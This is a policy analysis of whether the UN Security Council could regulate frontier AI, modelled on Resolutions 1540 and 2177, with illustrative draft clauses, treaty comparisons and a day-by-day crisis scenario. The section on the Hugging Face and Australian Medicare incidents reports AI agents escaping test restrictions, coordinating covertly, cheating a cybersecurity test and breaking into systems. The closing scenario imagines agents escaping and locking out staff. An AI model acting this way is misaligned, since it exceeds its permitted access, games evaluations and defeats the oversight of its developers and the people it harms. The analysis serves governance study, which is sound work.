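The UN already has two AI bodies with far wider participation than the Council. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, to assess the evidence. On 25 September 2025, the day after South Korea's debate, it opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss policy. Guterres said the panel gives every country the same evidence and the Dialogue gives them all a voice. The Arms Control Association notes that the Dialogue's opening session concentrated on AI's social, economic and scientific effects and did not address its military side.

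Neither body can bind states, but they may help or hinder action by the Council. The panel can give the Council evidence, as it did through Bengio's briefing in September 2026. But a government that opposes a Council resolution can argue that AI belongs in the Dialogue, where developing countries have a seat. Russia and India used that argument against the climate draft in 2021, and it would have wide appeal on AI. In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, and many of the states that mentioned it have never served on the Council.

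Britain has since named its G20 project the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its presidency to seek the compact (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These overlap closely with what the briefers asked the Council for in September.

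All five permanent members belong to the G20, along with India, Japan, Brazil and other large economies. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact there, just as it could veto a resolution. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so one would be easier for the United States to sign. If the full G20 refused, Britain could lead a smaller group of willing countries. Most UN members would again have no part in writing the text.

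Daniel Forti, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". That may overstate the Council's own role, since neither their report nor Xinhua's mentions a draft resolution on frontier AI at the September meeting.

### Where they agree and what they might veto

The permanent members' views on AI overlap slightly. All five were willing to discuss AI's risks in the Council. Russia, Britain and France explicitly support human control or better control of risks, and China wants security considered alongside development. The United States and China disagree about nearly everything else about AI, but both saw some use in telling each other about serious incidents.

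Any conclusion about future votes is an inference from speeches, from drafts that the permanent members have blocked, and from the interests of those members' industries.

| Possible Council text | Who might veto it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call for dialogue and better evidence | Probably nobody, if it promises no new institution | All five already take part in such dialogue |
| A request to report serious incidents | Possibly the United States or Russia | Both would ask who receives the reports |
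| A duty to stop non-state actors using AI for biological weapons | Perhaps nobody | It is close to what Resolution 1540 already requires |
| Binding licensing or testing of frontier models | The United States, probably Russia | One rejects global governance, the other wants national control |
| An international inspectorate for developers | The United States and Russia, perhaps China | It would give outsiders access to sensitive technology |
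| Limits on states' own military AI | The United States, Russia or China | They are developing it themselves |

The last row has some direct support, since the Center on International Cooperation expects permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulating it. The row on biological weapons is the most uncertain. A text about terrorists might pass easily, but probably not if it included a clause on testing American models. A permanent member that disliked a draft could also abstain, but if the United States, Russia and China all abstained, Britain and France would need seven of the ten elected members to vote with them to adopt it.

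The United States currently holds the firmest position, but it may also be the most likely to change. It convened the Council's second meeting on AI in December 2024, then rejected central control nine months later, after a change of president. Another change of president could remove the American objection to binding rules, but Russia would still demand national control and consensus.

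## Whether an AI resolution could follow Resolution 1540

A government that wanted the Security Council to adopt a version of Resolution 1540 for AI would first have to choose its target. It could target terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, a danger similar to the one the Council addressed in 2004, or the companies that build frontier models, whose systems were the main worry at the September 2026 meeting. The clauses in this section illustrate a narrow draft against misuse and a broad draft on developers. No government has proposed them.

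### A narrow draft against misuse

*Illustration.* Acting under Chapter VII, the Council:

1. *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from using an AI system to develop, acquire, manufacture or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, and from supplying an AI system to anyone for that purpose;
2. *Decides* that all States shall require developers and providers of highly capable AI models to test whether the models can help to make such weapons, and to take effective measures against that use;
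3. *Decides* that AI models and software adapted for making such weapons are "related materials" under Resolution 1540;
4. *Requests* the 1540 Committee to add these measures to its matrix and to report on them within a year.

Clause 1 would change the law very little. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to ban non-state actors from making these weapons, whatever tools they use. A sect that produces nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same offence as one that works from a textbook. States must also ban assisting such a project, which covers only some of the people who might supply the AI. Resolution 1540 doesn't specify what a helper must have known, so that depends on national criminal law, which usually requires knowledge or intent.

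| Supplier | Does Resolution 1540 already reach the supplier? | What the narrow draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer who trains a model on nerve-agent recipes and sells it to a sect | Yes, for assisting | An explicit mention of AI |
| A company whose general chatbot answers a sect member's disguised questions | Probably not, if the company did not know | A duty to test and take precautions |
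| A developer who publishes weights, from which a stranger removes the safeguards | Probably not | A duty to test before release |

Most of what is new is therefore in clause 2, which concerns careless suppliers and would make governments regulate a product before anyone has misused it. One reason to intervene that early, given in Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, is that decisions about whether and how to release an advanced model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

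### Does "related materials" include a model?

Writers on Resolution 1540 disagree about whether its existing text covers AI. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) say the binding mandate already exists, and they want governments to affirm, inside and outside the 1540 Committee, that it extends to AI that could help non-state actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. That would require no new resolution.

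Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* takes the opposite view. Nicolini argues that AI is not a "means of delivery", because it improves missiles and drones but is not itself a missile or drone. Nicolini also argues that AI is not a "related material", because that category has always covered things such as toxins, precursor chemicals and special equipment, and states have never treated AI systems as part of it. Nicolini concludes that covering AI would require a substantial amendment or a new resolution.

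The point about state practice is good, but the rest is less convincing. Resolution 1540 defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology", so an item need not be physical. Nicolini's study also concentrates on drones and other AI-enabled conventional weapons, and expressly excludes the use of AI to help make nuclear, chemical or biological ones. Its main case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that, according to a UN panel, may have attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human control. Resolution 1540 does not cover such a drone, but that has little bearing on a model that designs a pathogen.

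Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, takes a position between these two. Punzi argues that an autonomous system built to deliver a weapon of mass destruction would count as a means of delivery, but that dual-use technology seems to be excluded because the provisions all refer to items with a specific weapons purpose. This is right about means of delivery, whose definition includes the words "specially designed", but wrong about related materials, which need only be usable for such weapons. That is why a customs officer can hold a container of valves meant for a fertiliser plant.

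The main obstacle is the requirement that related materials be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or included on a national control list. Nicolini reports that the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which supplier states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, does not regulate AI algorithms. But a government could add certain models to its own list at any time, and its duties under paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 would then arguably apply to them. A model trained to design toxins would be a natural candidate, but a general-purpose chatbot would be a poor one because the state would have to control millions of harmless users.

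The Council has also left some room for a broader reading. Punzi notes that it has since expressed concern in Resolutions 2325 and 2663 that non-state actors could exploit rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation. In March 2026 the UK government told the Council that the rapid spread of new technologies had made the threat "more acute, not less". The Committee's next comprehensive review, due by December 2027, would be an obvious occasion to say that these technologies include AI, although a single member could block the statement.

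### What a narrow resolution could achieve

Even a well-drafted ban would be hard to enforce. Pan and Cheng point out that someone who runs a capable open-weight model on local hardware leaves no record with a cloud provider. The model's developer cannot see the user's questions, restore safeguards the user has removed or check what the answers are for. Police would usually learn that AI was involved only after finding the laboratory.

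By 2016, many governments had also not passed the ban on biological weapons to which they would be adding an AI clause, and most had no law requiring producers to account for dangerous biological materials. If AI makes expert knowledge easier to obtain, access to materials and equipment becomes a more important barrier. Using money and lawyers' time to fully implement the biological part of Resolution 1540 might therefore reduce the danger more than a new resolution on AI would. Governments could do both, but this would add work for small ministries that already struggle to report.

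A new resolution would still have some value. It would make clear to prosecutors and companies that the existing bans apply to AI, and add AI to the questions the 1540 Committee's experts ask every state. It would also give governments a reason to regulate the careless release of AI models.

This resolution has better political prospects than any other binding text on AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a narrow ban of this sort in September 2026. A year earlier, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system", as Fluegel (2025) reports. That pledge concerned using AI to catch violators, not restricting AI, so it suggests American support for clause 1 but not for clause 2. A sponsor could drop the testing duty to avoid a veto, but the resolution would then mostly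 restate Resolution 1540.

### A broad draft on frontier developers

*Illustration.* Acting under Chapter VII, the Council:

1. *Decides* that all States shall prohibit the training or deployment of frontier AI models on their territory without a licence from a national authority, which shall grant one only after independent tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and of the developer's ability to control it;
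2. *Decides* that all States shall require developers to protect the weights of such models against theft, and to obtain the authority's approval before publishing them;
3. *Decides* that all States shall keep a register of advanced AI chips on their territory and control their export, re-export and transit;
4. *Decides* that all States shall require developers to report serious incidents to the authority within three days, and shall inform any other State that an incident may affect.

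A new committee would set the threshold at which a model counts as frontier, and revise it.

The Council would need a new threat finding for the AI resolution. The finding in Resolution 1540, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers only the "proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as their means of ...". It would support rules on AI that helps make such weapons, but not rules on a system that escapes its developer's control and attacks computer networks.

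### Why authorisation is not enough

Resolution 1540 aims to keep weapons out of the hands of people who act without a state's authority. Frontier developers are lawful companies, several of them among the most valuable in the world, and licensing them would only make their lawful status clearer. Licensing would mostly solve the problem the Council had in mind for chemical weapons, but it might not for frontier models.

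The contrast is smaller than it appears, because paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 also applies to lawful industry. A chemical company must account for its sensitive materials, guard them and get permission to export them. Clauses 2 and 3 of the broad draft follow this approach quite closely. But such controls rest on the assumption that the material is safe as long as it stays with its authorised owner.

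Nobody had stolen OpenAI's models when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so even perfect protection against theft of the weights would not have prevented the attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

Arguing that an escaped AI agent is itself an "entity" acting without lawful authority, and so a non-state actor, would not help close the gap. A state cannot deter or imprison software, so it would still have to impose the duty on the developer.

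Resolution 1540 also does not cover the danger from governments themselves. A state laboratory that trained a dangerous model on official orders would fall outside any AI resolution that used the same definition of a non-state actor. If the Council tried to extend the rules to state programmes, Article 26 of the Charter would be an obstacle, because it makes the Council's plans for regulating armaments only proposals to members. The permanent members' own military plans would be another. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper from Oxford, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

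That finding is a strong argument against expecting limits on military AI. It is a weaker argument against expecting rules for companies, because a government can restrict its companies while keeping its own programme. But governments may find the two harder to separate if their armed forces rely on models from the same companies.

### Weapons materials beside weights and chips

Resolution 1540 could draw on decades of work by treaty bodies and supplier groups, but an AI resolution would have much less to borrow.

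| | Weapons materials | Model weights and AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed lists | Supplier groups publish detailed ones | None; proposals disagree even on the threshold |
| Physical chokepoints | Strong for nuclear material, weaker for chemicals and pathogens | Strong for advanced chips, none for published weights |
| Copying | Making more takes equipment and time, though pathogens grow | Anyone with the file can copy it in full |
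| Treaties to build on | Three, with agencies for two of them | Useful against biological misuse, very little on loss of control |
| Verification | Inspectors for nuclear and chemical materials | Chips can be counted; capabilities are hard to certify |

A customs officer can look up a toxic chemical by name on a control list. Most proposals for AI instead identify models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the strictest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the most lenient. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the general-purpose models it regulates most heavily.

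Any such threshold also goes out of date quickly. Better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same computation, whereas sarin's toxicity has not changed since the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. Scholefield and colleagues cite experts who would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. The Council could not pass resolutions that frequently, so it would have to leave the revisions to a committee. If that committee worked like the 1540 Committee, any one of its fifteen members could block a revision by objecting.

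**Chokepoints.** Chips are the best counterpart to nuclear material. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) reports that companies in the United States and allied countries designed nearly all the leading chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated their manufacture. Doing the same work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. A developer also needs thousands of advanced chips for one project, which is difficult to hide. Clause 3 therefore has the closest model in Resolution 1540 of any part of the broad draft. It would give port states a real task, because smugglers could send chips through their docks as they do valves.

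But a chokepoint works only while few countries can make the item. Export controls also give the countries they exclude a reason to build their own chip industries.

Resolution 1540 requires accounting, which works for plutonium because an inspector can weigh it and notice that some is missing. Someone who steals an AI model copies a file and leaves the original in place, so accounting would not reveal the theft, and security has to prevent the copying. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it slightly further on dangerous data.

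**Treaties.** Resolution 1373 took its offences from a convention on terrorist financing, and Resolution 1540 refers to three weapons treaties. The narrow AI draft could rely on the same three. No comparable treaty covers licensing or loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues identify the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first binding international treaty on AI, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Security Council would have to invent detailed rules for an industry, the task critics in 2004 considered it least suited to.

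**Verification.** Nuclear inspectors benefit from a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work, since a country can run many power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Tests cannot yet draw that line reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying in 2024 that its evaluations could not act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

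Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Oxford paper on international governance, however, warns that some of the difficulties may have no technical solution.

Resolution 1540 has managed without inspectors, but governments could have more to gain from evading an AI resolution. A government that neglects its controls on pathogens gains no advantage over its neighbours beyond saving some money, whereas one that quietly lets its companies ignore a licensing rule might gain a lead in the most important technology of the time. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was complying, and a voluntary national report would not provide it.

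### How long a capability stays with a few companies

In 2025 Yejin Choi told the Security Council that progress in AI was too concentrated in a handful of companies and countries (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025). Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together account for more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available closed models come from American companies, and the strongest open-weight model comes from a Chinese company. A requirement that every state license its frontier developers would therefore cover no companies in most states.

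The results of frontier development spread much faster than the ability to carry it out. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that people could freely download many models just one generation behind the cutting edge. The gap between an open-weight model and the leading models may be smaller or larger in a particular dangerous skill than in general ability.

Suppose that on 1 January a closed model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. People could download an open-weight model with the same ability at the beginning of April if open-weight models took three months to catch up, or at the beginning of August if they took seven. Resolution 1540 gave governments six months just to send a first report, and Germany needed almost a year to create one of the offences that Resolution 1373 required.

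For misuse, universal duties matter immediately, because even a state with no AI industry has residents who can download a model. Governments would need to have the laws ready before the capability appears. Universal duties on developers are less urgent, because rules in the United States and China would cover most of the relevant companies in the near term. A universal order would add little unless developers moved elsewhere to avoid those rules.

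How soon that might happen is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are for a complete halt, which is far stricter than licensing, but they give a rough idea of how long the two governments could go without other countries' cooperation.

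American licensing alone would not stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Since a Chinese company publishes the leading open-weight model, the requirement to get approval before publishing weights would mainly affect China. The Chinese government would have to accept that requirement, and the US government would have to accept the licensing of its largest AI companies.

### The conditions for legitimate Council law

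Even defenders of Council legislation set conditions for it, and the narrow draft meets them far better.

| Condition | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine link to international peace | Strong, since the Council found it in 2004 | Plausible for large cyberattacks and loss of control, weak for most commercial AI |
| Urgency | Fairly strong, given how fast models spread | Disputed, because it rests partly on forecasts |
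| Existing law inadequate | Partly; the main gap is careless supply | Yes |
| Proportionality | Good, if only the most capable models need tests | Poor for states without developers or chips |
| Delimited field | Yes | Only as clear as the threshold |
| Formal equality | Yes | On paper, though chip controls would favour present leaders |
| Wide support | Likely | Doubtful |

Sponsors of either draft could satisfy the remaining procedural condition by holding an open debate before they settled the text.

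Urgency is the hardest condition to judge. The Council acted in 2001 after an attack and in 2004 after the exposure of a smuggling network. By the autumn of 2026, there had been only limited incidents of loss of control. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) argues that waiting could be a mistake, because a technology's effects on peace may become fully visible only once it is widely used, when the risks are harder to contain. This is a good reason for the Council to prepare but a weaker reason for a permanent law, since almost any new technology could turn out to be dangerous later. A clause that ended the duties after five years unless the Council renewed them would partly address this concern, though any permanent member could then veto the renewal.

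The broad draft would also impose the same obligations on every state but affect them unequally. A state without advanced chips would have to regulate their transit and might find it harder to obtain any. India made a similar complaint about export controls in 2004. Even if every government ran a chip register under the same clause, most of the chips would remain with those that already had them.

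AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole approach because AI is a general-purpose technology. It compares AI's possible contribution to weapons with that of training more physicists, whom nobody regulates in this way. AI is indeed general-purpose. Xinhua reported that, at the meeting where he asked for a ban on AI-made biological weapons, Amodei also described a molecular discovery by Anthropic that might lead to a new method of gene editing.

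The comparison with physicists is less persuasive. A university takes years to train a physicist and can't copy her, whereas a published model is available to everyone on the same day. States already regulate valves, fermenters and pathogens that have mainly peaceful uses, so dual use alone is no reason to leave something unregulated. The objection is strongest against the broad draft, which would regulate a model because of its general power, and weak against a ban on a particular use.

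### Treaties, coalitions and the Council

Proposals to extend Resolution 1540 and proposals to regulate frontier AI have mostly developed separately. Pan, Cheng, Punzi and Nicolini start from weapons and ask how Resolution 1540 could deal with AI. Nicolini weighs amending it against adopting a new Council resolution. An amendment would use a system that governments already understand, but could stretch it beyond its purpose and meet resistance from technologically advanced states. A new resolution could be written for the technology, but could take years to negotiate. In Nicolini's sketch, it would make states control access to cloud computing for AI training and set up international oversight of private developers.

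For the narrow draft, amending or even reinterpreting Resolution 1540 seems the better choice, because it would keep one set of offences and one committee. The broad draft would overload the resolution, because experts who check whether a country guards its pathogens are not equipped to judge whether a developer can control an AI agent.

In addition to commands, Pan and Cheng suggest a global tax on AI that rises with a product's potential to contribute to nuclear, biological and similar dangers, with credits for companies that help to prevent proliferation. A General Assembly expert group would study how to implement this. The scheme would reward careful developers without requiring every state to run a licensing office. But the tax would be hard to collect on models that people download free, which are the ones that worry Pan and Cheng most.

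Scholefield and colleagues found in their review that people who start from frontier AI usually prefer a treaty. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would require strict oversight of models above a computation threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developer's security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These provisions are similar to much of clauses 1 and 2 of the broad draft, except that states would have agreed to them.

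Other plans give states a reason to join that a Council order lacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. Members would have to track their chips and align their domestic rules with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. This is closer to the Financial Action Task Force's approach than to Resolution 1540, because a country that failed to comply would lose access to something it wanted. States have faced no comparable penalty for ignoring the 1540 Committee.

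The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, goes much further. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². An executive council would run it, with the United States and China as the first members, and members could use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. The design openly reflects the power of the two countries, but many governments that objected to fifteen states making law in 2004 would presumably object more strongly to two doing so.

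Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than control the technology itself. They recommend norms of behaviour, compulsory risk assessments by companies, and a rule that makes each country responsible for what its companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does for activities in space. They also suggest that countries notify each other of dangerous incidents or large training runs, as American and Soviet warships did for dangerous manoeuvres under a Cold War agreement. Norms between governments fit incidents at frontier companies rather well, but they would do little to restrain a sect with a downloaded model, for which criminal law is better suited.

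A domestic law could achieve much of what the broad draft is for. Amodei has argued that AI models should have to undergo third-party testing and that the government should be able to block those with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Such an American law would cover several of the leading developers without a Security Council vote. It would not bind China, which is the main reason an international commitment would be valuable.

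### What would survive the negotiations

Going by their public positions, the United States would remove the licensing clause from the broad draft, China would probably resist the chip controls, and Russia would oppose any outside check on national rules.

The sponsors of Resolution 1540 responded to similar pressures by requiring "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word. The same method might work for an AI resolution. Clause 1 could become a duty to adopt "appropriate effective measures, in accordance with national procedures, to address serious risks from frontier AI". The clause on incidents could require a report to the national authority and let that authority decide whether to tell anyone else.

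Vague duties had some use in 2004 because many countries had no relevant law, and even a modest statute closed a possible route for smugglers. Frontier AI development is concentrated in so few places that a hundred new statutes elsewhere would matter much less than one in the United States or China. Under the softened clause, both governments could declare their existing rules appropriate and would not have to change how they treat their leading developers.

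## Whether an AI declaration could follow the Ebola resolution

If the permanent members would weaken every duty in a binding AI resolution, its sponsors could propose one without duties. The Security Council could declare that an AI danger threatens international peace and security and then make requests, as it did for Ebola in Resolution 2177. No state would have to pass a law, so nobody could complain, as many did about Resolution 1540 in 2004, that fifteen governments were legislating for the rest.

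### What a declaration would add

A declaration would draw less new attention to AI than Resolution 2177 drew to Ebola, because governments are already discussing AI. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" to set shared rules (UN News, 2026). Two months later, most speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI.

A place on the Council's agenda would be more useful. Resolution 2177 uses the word "decides" only once, to keep Ebola on the agenda, and AI still has no agenda item of its own. A resolution could also ask the Secretary-General to report regularly and to appoint one official to coordinate the UN agencies. The Secretary-General could do most of this without being asked, since Ban Ki-moon set up the Ebola mission UNMEER on his own authority. But a permanent member that had voted for the request would find it harder to complain later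 that the UN was exceeding its role.

A declaration would give political cover to governments that already want to regulate. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reports that Australia's government is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. If companies warned that the law would drive away investment, ministers could answer that the Council had recognised the danger, with the United States voting in favour. But a declaration would have little effect on a government that wants to do the opposite. In 2014 Australia stopped processing visas from the countries affected by Ebola a few weeks after voting for a resolution against such restrictions.

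A finding under Article 39 would also open the way to binding measures under Chapter VII. That gain is limited, because the Council can make the finding and impose the measures in one resolution, and any later measure would still be subject to the veto. The finding would be more useful in later debates, because a member that had agreed that AI threatens peace could hardly argue that the subject belonged in another forum. Opponents of binding rules can see this too, and Russia vetoed the 2021 climate draft even though it imposed no duties.

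A declaration would not oblige developers or their home states to do anything. After the vote, OpenAI could train its next model as before, and the United States would breach no obligation by allowing it. A request to report incidents would be no more binding than the 2014 request to lift travel restrictions, which dozens of governments ignored.

### Hugging Face and the Australian portal

Two incidents in 2026 might have given the Council an occasion for such a declaration. In the first, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no human directed the individual steps. On 10 July the agents found login details for Hugging Face, a platform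 that hosts AI models, and by 12 July they had wide access to its systems. They were trying to cheat on a very difficult cybersecurity test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the harm as the loss of limited private data and some of the company's credentials.

The second took place three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but came to light later. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent read public and non-public files (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health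 website*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

The Council set no numerical threshold in 2014, but the resolution and the speeches show what members thought made Ebola a threat. The two incidents had little in common with Ebola in those respects.

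| | Ebola, September 2014 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Australian portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 2,500 | None reported | None reported |
| Direction | Cases doubling every three weeks | Over within weeks | Over before the government knew |
| Effect on states | Three fragile states losing stability | None | Embarrassment, and a closed website |
| Could the victim cope? | No | Yes | Yes |
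| Whom did the victim turn to? | The Secretary-General | The police | The company, and Australia's own agencies |
| Across borders? | Yes | The agents used systems in several regions | Yes |

Neither incident would have met the 2014 standard. The Council could still have called either one a threat to peace, but nine members would have needed a reason to do so for a contained break-in when they do not for most criminal hacking.

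The incidents are more useful as evidence of what might happen later. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel press release that includes his statement, adds that keeping AI safe may now concern "collective security" and not only how companies are run. That phrase would be an obvious choice for a Council draft. But the panel does not predict severe loss of control, and its brief gives no probability or date for it.

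*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to the panel's whole approach, arguing that it treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects a tested remedy, holding companies liable. OpenAI's own account partly supports this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. The panel, too, says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

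The aftermath in Australia also fits their view. AsiaOne reported that the government's investigation would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the company then apologised and that one of its executives was due to appear before a parliamentary inquiry into AI. National institutions could handle all of this without the Council. In the United States, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) found that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in AI regulation, which American lawmakers could repair themselves.

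So Tucker and colleagues have the stronger argument about these two cases. Their remedy is less reassuring for a much larger failure, because a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, and courts award them after the harm. Article 39 applies whether or not a danger began with negligence, and the Council did not ask who was to blame for Ebola.

### Acting on a forecast

The Ebola finding was partly a forecast. The Council said the outbreak "may lead to" unrest, and the worst predictions did not come true. But it was extrapolating from a disease that doctors had known since 1976 and from deaths they could count. The evidence on AI is thinner. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that in July 2026 the UN panel warned that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well and that such evidence is lagging behind the technology.

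Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must act despite this uncertainty. They note that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but that most of those who warn of it think the risk too unclear to dismiss. They then apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. In their view, the duty itself comes from human rights law, because the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that together these rules already oblige every state to regulate AI's potential to destroy humanity.

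The weakest part of the argument is the status of the principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what it requires in law, and a government that rejects it as a general rule would not accept the conclusion. The duty they describe also falls on states, so extending it to the Security Council requires a basis in the Charter. Article 1 offers some support, since it gives the UN the purpose of taking collective measures for the "prevention and removal" of threats to the peace. A body responsible for prevention must sometimes act before a threat has killed anyone, as the Council did when it adopted Resolution 1540 even though no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon.

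If the duty already exists, a Council declaration would not need to create it and could just call on states to meet it, much as the Council urged them in 2014 to follow WHO's recommendations. Such a clause would give the argument of Druzin and colleagues a prominent endorsement, so governments that dispute the argument would probably insist on deleting the clause.

The main reply to the precautionary argument is that it would weaken a limit on the Council's power. A threat finding is one of the few legal barriers between the Council and compulsory measures, and no court regularly checks it. If a plausible forecast were enough, the Council could make the same finding about gene editing or about dimming sunlight to cool the climate. Russia's 2021 warning about pretexts for acting against disliked governments was exaggerated for the climate draft, but the warning would be fairer if the Council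 required only that experts could not rule out a disaster. Precaution can also be a reason not to regulate, because people die when medical research is delayed too.

A declaration without duties does much less damage than an order if the forecast proves wrong, so it should need less evidence. But sponsors want it partly as a foundation for orders. The Council could limit that use by adopting the weaker formula of the first COVID-19 resolution, "likely to endanger", which does not provide a basis for sanctions. It chose those words although the disease had by then killed around half a million people. They would also suit a danger that is still mostly a forecast. The Council could keep "threat" for an incident whose extent it can describe, as it did with Ebola.

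### A severe incident, day by day

Suppose agents from an American company's unreleased model leave their test environment and spread through a cloud service that hospitals and electricity companies use in nine countries. The agents are only looking for computing power, but they lock out the staff who run the machines.

On day 1, hospitals in three countries lose access to patient records. Each government assumes criminals are responsible and calls its own cybersecurity agency, and nobody contacts the UN.

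On day 2, the electricity fails in two neighbouring states with a disputed border. Each suspects the other, and one moves troops. The accident now resembles the cases the Security Council usually handles, because a false accusation could start a war.

On day 3, the cloud company discovers that AI agents are causing the failures, but not whose agents they are. One of the two neighbours asks for an urgent Security Council meeting. Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring such a situation to the Council, and Article 99 lets the Secretary-General do so. If a permanent member objects to discussing it, nine votes are enough to overrule the objection, because the question is procedural. That evening the fifteen members could agree on a press statement asking governments not to retaliate before they know the facts.

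**Day 5.** The developer recognises its model in the records and tells the US government. If the American–Chinese notification arrangement is working, Beijing may hear about it before the Council does.

By day 7, three hundred patients have died. The poorer countries have too few engineers to rebuild their systems, and their leaders write to the Secretary-General, as three West African presidents did in 2014. The Council now faces deaths, cross-border spread, unstable states and requests for help.

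**Day 10.** The Council votes on a text such as this one.

*Illustration.* The Council,

*Determining* that the unprecedented extent of the disruption by autonomous AI agents constitutes a threat to international peace and security,

1. *Calls on* all States to share at once any technical information that could help others to stop the agents;
2. *Urges* AI developers and cloud companies to preserve their records and to help affected States restore essential services;
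3. *Requests* the Secretary-General to coordinate assistance and to report within thirty days;
4. *Decides* to remain seized of the matter.

This draft could plausibly pass. It does not name the company or the United States, and it does not create a new institution, which is what the United States objected to in September 2026. China could support it as help for developing countries. A fifth clause asking states to suspend training similar models would probably lose the American vote, and a clause asking for an international investigation of the company might too.

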